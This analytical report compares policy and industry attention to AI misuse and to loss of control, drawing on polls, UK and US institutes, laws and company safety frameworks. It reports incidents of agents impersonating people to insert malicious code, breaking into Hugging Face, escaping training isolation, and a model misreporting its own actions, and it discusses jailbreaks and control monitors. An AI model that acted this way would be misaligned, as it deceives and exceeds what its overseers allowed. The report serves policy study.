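This evidence doesn't settle the matter. The first survey had 2,777 respondents, and the third who dropped out may have been the ones who cared least. School strikes and Australian bushfires may have raised concern about the climate just before the virus lowered it. The questions mostly measured beliefs, which can persist after worry fades. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review of what causes stress in young people, calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed, with some studies finding that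 worry about the climate decreased during the pandemic or wars.

Evensen and colleagues suspect that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry after a decade or more of growing familiarity. Fewer people have worried about losing control of AI for that long, so a crisis might displace that worry more easily. But unlike a virus and the climate, an AI company's misconduct and an AI system's misbehaviour often appear in the same news story.

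### Search traffic and grants

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, examined how campaigners against AI's present harms had fared after extinction became a popular subject that spring. He disclosed that his own work was closer to the extinction camp. His comparison is relevant to the divide between actors and accidents because many of these campaigners criticise the power of technology companies, while the extinction warnings were largely about losing control of AI.

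He tracked Google searches for 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright and the names of well-known campaigners, and estimated how each responded when interest in extinction rose. For ten of them, the effect was too small to tell apart from zero. Searches rose for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. They fell moderately for copyright and very slightly for "AI ethics". The estimates are rough because his method assumed that nothing he had left out affected both kinds of search, which he admitted was false. On Twitter, several critics of the technology companies gained followers faster during and after the wave of extinction stories, perhaps because journalists wanted someone to give the other side.

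Grants for work on present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so these commitments could reflect their views from before the spring.

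Grunewald found a little evidence that concern about extinction does crowd out other concerns. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks were related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. He gave this less weight than President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, because an international summit tends to concentrate on dangers that cross borders. He also doubted the popular argument that environmentalists never complain of distraction. Those who care mainly about issues such as habitat loss do complain that climate change gets all the attention, he wrote, but there are few of them.

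He concluded that attention to extinction probably hadn't harmed the other cause so far. He also came to think the dispute was unimportant, because people who agreed about how large each danger was would have nothing left to argue about. That may be too hopeful, since two legislators can agree on the size of both dangers and still disagree about which bill to take up first.

### Polls on safety and beating China

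Several pollsters have asked Americans about safety, about leading the world in AI, or about choosing between them. *AI Toplines* (2026) is by the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that, according to TIME, advocates "a more cautious path" in AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports surveys by Change Research, the polling company Swartz works for. Two research organisations, RAND in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), asked only about leadership.

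| Survey | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TIME (AI Policy Institute), June 2024 | Use America's lead to enforce safety restrictions on every country, or build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | More safety review, or help American companies develop AI quickly | 69% to 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Keep AI from America's enemies and keep its strategic advantage, or give developers freedom to innovate | 71% to 17% |
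| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of American leadership in AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave it 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Importance of American leadership in AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |

The RAND and Pew figures are closer than they look. If Pew's "somewhat" answers count as support, 77 percent of Americans think American leadership in AI matters, compared with 72 percent in RAND's survey. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but weren't any more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concluded that the worry comes from feelings about China in general. It may also come from a mistaken idea of who is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI and 12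 percent thought the United States was, although the best American models are some months ahead.

The AI Policy Institute's 69 to 19 result is weaker evidence of concern about accidents than it seems. The poll's preamble mentioned "foreign competitors" without naming China. The safety option was to check models for risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure, most of which involve people using AI to attack. Voters who chose it may have been more afraid of terrorists than of a system that escapes control.

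AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 84 percent of the 1,007 likely voters in the same poll agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. This figure is probably too high, because the statement combined two claims and came without a counterargument, and people answering surveys tend to agree with statements they are shown.

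Even so, the poll is useful because the same people answered every question. If 84 percent worried about control and 71 percent put keeping AI from enemies ahead of developers' freedom, at least 55 percent must have done both. Most voters therefore hold both concerns, though they may rank them differently. Swartz reached the same conclusion from Change Research's March 2025 survey, in which a majority wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. He doesn't report how large these majorities were.

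Only one question in the institute's poll used China as an argument against a safety proposal. Pollsters asked voters about shared international standards and told them that opponents feared adversaries like China would carry on without restrictions. Fifty-five percent of voters supported the standards, compared with 59 to 78 percent for various kinds of federal oversight. Mentioning China may have reduced support, or voters may like treaties less than domestic rules.

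Another 2026 poll found that AI guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Semafor). The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, paid for the poll and so had an interest in the result.

Academic researchers with no campaign behind them have found a similar preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered without asking people directly. Proposals that put safety first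 won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was among the strongest in the United States. In China it was in the same direction but too weak to rule out chance.

People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international AI rules, but Americans had no clear preference and people in China preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg think this difference reflects the competitive positions of the United States and China as the two leading AI powers, though it is hard to be sure with only two such countries. If they are right, rivalry affects people's trust in shared rules more than their desire for safety.

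### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have given people either an actor-centred or an accident-centred account of an AI danger and then measured their concern about both kinds. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would be a good case to use. One group could read that staff saw the alerts and let the tests continue, another could read that the models looked for a way out, and a third could read about something unrelated. Everyone could then divide a fixed sum between investigating companies and researching alignment. A fixed sum would force a trade-off, whereas a rating scale would let people call both dangers extremely serious.

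No one has yet run a direct test, but the nearest experiments give some reason to doubt that worrying about people drives out worrying about machines, at least after a few minutes of reading. They provide very little evidence about people's priorities. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The researchers argue that when few voters put an issue near the top of their list, lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens to it. A senator therefore risks little by ignoring the 84 percent who worry about losing control of AI, unless some of them would change their vote over it.

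## How governments have divided their attention

Few people base their vote on AI, so ministers and officials have mostly chosen which of its dangers to work on. Britain's choices are the easiest to follow, because its government publicly renamed its AI institute, and the institute has published a great deal of work from before and after the change.

### A new name in Britain

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study and test the most capable models. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explained the new name by listing misuses of AI, such as making chemical and biological weapons, attacking computer networks and committing fraud. A new criminal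 misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle promised to protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned AI systems that might act against their makers' wishes.

Outsiders took this as a change of purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported that the institute would now devote itself to countering AI cyber threats. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wrote in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) that the government was turning towards defence and national security. But Kyle had also said that the institute's work "won't change".

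Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Most of the letter repeats the Munich announcement, which described misuse. Near the end, he cites the International AI Safety Report and accepts that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He says that nobody yet knows the full extent of these risks and that the government must not ignore them. Neither statement committed him to spending anything on accidents, so the institute's next actions are a better test of the government's priorities.

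### What the institute did under its new name

Even under its old name, the institute did not work mainly on accidents. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes tests in four areas: hacking, chemistry and biology, the safeguards that stop users from getting dangerous help, and autonomous systems. Only the tests of autonomous systems were mostly about AI acting on its own.

A month after the renaming, AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* advertised jobs in one team to counter misuse and in two, Control and Alignment, to counter loss of control. It said misuse safeguards aren't enough because they are built to stop a human user who asks for something harmful, and a misaligned AI might deliberately subvert them. Control measures, such as a second AI that monitors the first, are meant to work even if the first tries to subvert them. But the institute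 expected these measures to fail once systems became too capable for human auditors to check, so it also wanted research on alignment.

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, which followed in May 2025, leans more towards misuse. Three of its six areas of risk are cyber misuse, criminal misuse and "dual-use science", meaning research that could help people make weapons. Two others cover AI's effects on society and its power to manipulate people. Loss of control comes under "autonomous systems", and even there the definition begins with misuse "escalating out of control". The work it describes is more balanced. The institute had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, and planned to study whether models could hide their abilities during a test.

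AISI's blog has covered misuse and loss of control almost equally. Between the renaming and late October 2026, the institute published about 70 posts. Judging by titles and summaries, about 19 were on hacking, biology, crime and safeguards against malicious users, and about 17 were on misaligned systems, escapes from test environments and ways to keep AI under control. The others were mostly about testing methods, partnerships and persuasion. The institute first used the label "Control" on a post in April 2025, two months after it supposedly turned to security. The post counts measure publicity more than effort, and they probably understate the work on misuse, because the institute keeps much of its work on dangerous science secret.

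AISI's recruitment page, *Expression of Interest*, lists three sub-teams in the institute's Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems. One attacks companies' safeguards against misuse. Another looks for signs of misalignment, such as an AI sabotaging safety research, and the third tests companies' methods for controlling their own systems.

Spending is harder to divide, because AISI's *About* lists a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff but does not break either figure down by danger. In June 2025 the government's Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The one large sum set aside for accidents funds the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment and control. The project started in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million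 from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The £27 million is less than half of the institute's budget for one year, but it funds a subject that Kyle left out of his Munich announcement.

For loss of control, the renaming was mainly a change of label, and the institute added work on accidents under the new name. It did drop bias and freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other programmes in his department. People who worry about unfair treatment by AI had the best reason to complain about the new name, but keeping the old one would not have helped them if Kyle had still dropped those subjects.

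The government was slower to prepare for an accident than to study one. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked how it was coordinating its preparations for loss of control. Replying for the government in *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), a junior technology minister, mentioned the institute's research and the Alignment Project, and said that ministers would legislate if they found serious gaps. He didn't describe any plan for an emergency.

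### An accident during a misuse test

On July 28, 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes this to a hacking exercise that researchers had run 122 times with seven models to measure how much AI could help a hacker. They had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent posed as several people to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

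Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The institute said this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly outside a simulation without specific prompting. The test was meant to study misuse, but it also gave the institute some of its best evidence about accidents. A government that had cut its hacking research to make room for alignment would have missed that evidence.

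The incident also supports people who look for human decisions behind accidents, because government experts had made the kind of mistake for which others were blaming OpenAI. The institute admitted that it had no live monitoring of the exercise and hadn't reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. In some runs it had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

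After this and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, British officials began to talk much more about accidents. In August the National Cyber Security Centre, which usually deals with spies and criminals, commented on models that had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet. Its chief technology officer said that detecting such behaviour afterwards wouldn't be enough (NCSC, 2026). In September Onwurah, who had received Kyle's letter, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary promises from AI companies were still enough (Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). By then a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promoted Narayan to AI minister, abolished Kyle's old department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (2026).

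Narayan gave part of an answer in October. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that he would amend a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, including by having serious incidents and near misses identified and reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She said the duty to report might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of such incidents.

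The autumn Budget put more money behind the change of tone, though most of the AI security funding went to biological and cyber defence. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised £165 million for protection against biological threats, £130 million for two cyber defence schemes and an additional £120 million for the institute. Together these make up the £415 million for AI security reported in *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents.

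The new unit is the only item entirely about accidents, and it gets less than a seventh of the combined funding for the biological and cyber schemes. That comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because a well-defended hospital network keeps out rogue agents as well as criminals, and the institute's extra money will pay for both kinds of research. The unit, new in autumn 2026, is still a real addition because it deals with AI agents that attack without being told to, while the team the government created in February 2025 was for criminals who use AI.

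### The American centre

President Biden's administration created an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Unlike Kyle, he also rewrote its instructions in terms of competition. Its staff were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, study American adversaries' systems for back doors, and defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The list didn't include loss of control, which is hard to call demonstrable because its worst form has never happened.

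A month later the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan is mostly about beating China, but it also told agencies to fund research on interpretability, control and robustness. Its rationale was that developers don't fully understand how their models work, so it is risky to rely on them in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that Britain's programme came a week after the White House had called for similar funding. Competition with China gave the US government a reason to study accidents, although a call for funding doesn't guarantee a budget.

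CAISI's published work follows Lutnick's instructions more closely. In September 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely to obey hostile instructions planted in the material they were processing. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found it trailed the leading American models at hacking. These evaluations all concern rivals, or what malicious people could do with their products.

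The centre has paid some attention to models that fail on their own. In December 2025 its researchers wrote about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. The next month it asked companies for advice on securing AI agents, and its request covered the danger that a system nobody has tampered with might still pursue the wrong objectives. As in Britain, staff could classify this work as security.

The American centre gets about $10 million a year, against the British institute's £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. With so small a budget, it can't easily add a new subject without giving up something else. Staff who evaluate a Chinese model could have been testing an American one for signs of misalignment, so work on rivals is more likely to displace work on accidents there than in London. Without a published breakdown of staff time, outsiders can't tell how much this has happened.

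Two decisions in 2026 give firmer evidence of how Washington ranks its concerns. On June 12 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic attributed the suspension to American export controls, the laws that decide which foreigners may have a technology. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the signatories complained that the suspension had helped China, citing a blacklisted Chinese laboratory whose share price had roughly doubled.

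The same letter describes a case in which safety measures against hackers hampered the response to an accident. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, that company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help with the forensic work.

In September Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testing was complete, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026). By October 12 Narayan had announced that access was restored and that the institute was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is the clearest case in either country of one concern displacing work on others. For some weeks, a concern about who should see American models first kept the better-funded team from checking them for misuse or misalignment. The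 interruption was temporary and unrelated to China.

### Rules that cover both dangers

Covering both kinds of danger has been easier in international documents and laws, because adding a danger to a list doesn't require hiring anyone. The second International AI Safety Report puts crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and unreliable systems and loss of control under malfunctions. It reviews evidence and imposes no duties, but officials do draw on the series, as Kyle did when he cited the first report in his letter.

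The European Union turned a similar list into commitments. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that develop the most powerful models and sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, they must decide in advance what level is unacceptable, test the model, and report the results to the EU's AI Office.

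These main duties are the same for misuse and loss of control, but a few details apply to only one. Signatories must test whether outsiders can bypass a model's safeguards, which mainly protects against misuse. They must also protect the model's weights from the model itself, by treating it as a possible insider threat that might copy or sabotage them. If the weights are taken, whether by a thief or by the model, the company has five days to report it.

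California's SB 53 also applies one set of duties to both dangers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, published shortly before the bill became law, large developers have to publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report security incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments with the state in confidence and protect whistleblowers.

The law's definition of a catastrophic risk, though, emphasizes what the AI does more than what people do with it. It covers a single incident in which a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition includes an agent that carries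 out a cyberattack unsupervised, but seems to leave out a criminal who directs an AI through the same attack step by step. Kyle's list in Munich put more emphasis on the people who misuse AI.

SB 53 also has a duty aimed only at accidents. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. This duty applies even if nobody is hurt, whereas developers have to report other losses of control only if they cause death or injury. According to Onwurah's letter, OpenAI's agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board before they broke into Hugging Face. California's power to demand a report on this would depend on whether it counts as deceiving OpenAI and how much it increased catastrophic risk, both of which lawyers could dispute.

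### What would make Washington act

California's law can punish a company for staying silent but can't stop it from releasing a model. Several proposals in Congress would go further. The oldest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and to hand over code, training data and weights on request.

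Politico revealed on October 16, 2026, that Anthropic had circulated a different draft in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the draft's main rules. Independent evaluators would periodically examine the company and its models, and the company could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. If they found an imminent danger, they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

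| Text | Danger from people using AI | Danger from the system itself | Strongest government power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Loss of control | Removal from the market, under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Expert help with the same weapons | Evading control; unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes | Fines |
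| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Weaponisation by foreign adversaries | Loss of control, scheming | No release without testing |
| Anthropic's draft | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Evading the developer's controls | Suspension by a judge |

Every text in the table covers both concerns. The important difference is in what the government has to prove. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it wouldn't have to prove any danger, because developers would have to submit a model if the computation used to train it passed a threshold of 10^26 operations. This rule suits accidents well, since nobody needs to predict what will go wrong, but it would miss small dangerous models and cover large harmless ones.

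Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The same threshold applies to weapons, cyberattacks and escapes, but it would be much easier to meet for the first two. An evaluator can ask a model for help with a pathogen and show the judge its answer. To show that a model is about to escape and cause harm on that scale, the evaluator has to predict what it will do, and a misaligned model might behave well whenever it suspects a test. The draft would therefore probably stop many more models over misuse than over accidents.

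The year's accidents suggest how high the bar is. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* points out that none of the recent incidents caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. A judge would have to consider what a model might do next as well as what it had done, but the break-in at Hugging Face would be a weak basis for predicting 50 deaths. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first serious failure would also be the last, a power that requires proof of imminent catastrophe would come too late.

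The draft would also bar any other federal department or official from suspending a model, which would probably prevent a repeat of what happened to Anthropic in June. Anthropic would benefit from that, but it can fairly argue that a judge who has to hear evidence about a particular danger is a better safeguard than an export rule that can be used to shut a model off for reasons unrelated to safety.

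The main rival to Anthropic's draft in the House is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. When the draft leaked in mid-October, Congress still hadn't passed any federal AI law.

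Anthropic's draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents, and would require developers to report those incidents to the Commerce Department instead. Much of its language resembles California's. If Congress passed it, whether SB 53's rule about deceptive models survived would depend on how closely the federal definition of an incident matched California's. A less exact match could let a company avoid reporting a model that had deceived its own developers without hurting anyone.

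## How companies and researchers have divided their effort

While Congress debates who may stop a dangerous model, the companies that build the models mostly decide for themselves whether to stop one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a safety framework that lists the dangers the company tests for and the precautions it will take when a model becomes capable of causing them.

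### Three safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. If a model reaches the High level in a category, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development.

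In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the weapons category is about malicious users. Cybersecurity also covers the model's own behaviour and, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI put several other dangers from model behaviour on a separate research list, including models that copy themselves, hide their abilities during tests or undermine safeguards. It is developing tests for these dangers, but they don't yet meet its criteria for a tracked category.

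Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", beyond which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The levels for misuse by malicious users cover weapons, cyberattacks and, since September 2025, harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a written argument that the risk is manageable, before releasing the model (Google DeepMind, 2025).

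In April 2026 Google merged the sections of its Frontier Safety Framework on misalignment and on AI that does AI research. Combining them makes sense because an AI that does much of a laboratory's research has many chances to sabotage that research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement but objects that Google still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

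Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was the strictest as written. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans and relies heavily on risk reports, with a procedure for outside review.

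| Company | Dangers from malicious users | Dangers from the model itself | What would hold back a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Cyberattacks the model starts on its own, self-improvement | Reaching High or Critical without adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Misalignment, AI that does AI research | Reaching a critical level without an adequate safety case |
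| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Sabotage, AI that automates research | Leaders' judgment, informed by risk reports |

AI that does research fits the third column only loosely. People worry both that such a system will misbehave and that it will make its successors more capable faster than anyone can make them safe.

OpenAI and Anthropic both explicitly account for competitors. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the danger had changed and saying so publicly. Anthropic's policy has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

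This kind of exception is easier to defend for misuse than for accidents. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, withholding a similar one protects few people. But if a rival has released a model that might escape control, releasing a second one adds to the risk of an escape.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI slowed some of its work several times in 2026, and each time its models' own behaviour was at least part of the reason. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of the work on its next model, Astra. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity as another reason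 to tighten safeguards.

That announcement came days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI slowed down even though its closest competitor had just declined to. This counts against the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop alone, though a short pause after an embarrassing accident is fairly easy to make.

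In early September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find new flaws in secure systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human help. OpenAI released the model with extra protections and said it had strengthened its defences against harmful hacking by the model, "whether that’s due to misuse or misalignment". It also began to monitor everything Astra did inside the company and to require an alignment evaluation before employees could use it.

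On September 20 a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to be offline while it trained, reached a public chatbot through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That was much faster than in the summer, when the company took weeks to shut its models down. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added more precautions.

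Eight days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade planned for October. In internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reported that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story, did not name them. Without knowing the tests or the pass mark, outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

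In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between the upgraded model's persistence and the risk of unauthorised action. The upgrade was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task got hard. A model that keeps trying until it finishes is more useful, but also more likely to treat a limit as an obstacle. Jain explained the decision in terms of the model's conduct and its value to users, without mentioning competitors.

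OpenAI released a model that it considered capable of serious cyberattacks but held back an upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, that behaved worse. Its framework requires safeguards around models with dangerous abilities. OpenAI could have tried the same for bad behaviour, but safeguards that depend on a model's reports are less reliable when the model misreports its own actions. The problems that stopped Astra were not among the three tracked categories in the 2025 framework, so anyone judging OpenAI's priorities by that document alone would have underestimated how much weight it gave to accidents.

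### Anthropic's delays

On November 30, Anthropic announced several separate delays, prompted by different dangers, in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described them in its opening as a single six-week delay to a release.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because it feared misuse. It had found that its misuse classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests, weren't good enough for more capable models, and it set no date for resuming. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. This looks more like a precaution against the model's behaviour, although it would also help against a dishonest employee.

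Anthropic delayed pretraining its next system by six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage in building a model. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, so both kinds of risk played a part. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

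Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, to prevent a loop in which each AI builds its successor without human understanding.

Rivals are prominent in his explanation of why the company didn't go further. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also uses competitors to show how much six weeks matters. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wrote that a few months at most usually separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models usually trail them by no more than a year. He accepts that his strategy feeds the race, since Anthropic can set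 an example most effectively if it leads, and leading speeds up the whole field.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether Anthropic's delay was much of a sacrifice. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" when it filed to sell shares in October, and it released several models that autumn. Only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start training and when it actually will. The critic still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in the filing would have been a legal risk.

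Independent evaluators inside the company could check such dates. Anthropic has invited several, including the non-profit METR, and promised them what it calls employee-like access. But Mowshowitz thinks the companies haven't fully kept that promise, because full access would expose trade secrets.

### What outside forecasters expect

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much these steps would slow AI down. He works at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI could take over the research that improves it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used that project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so their results aren't an independent check on his.

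| Step | What it delays | Expected delay | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
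| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

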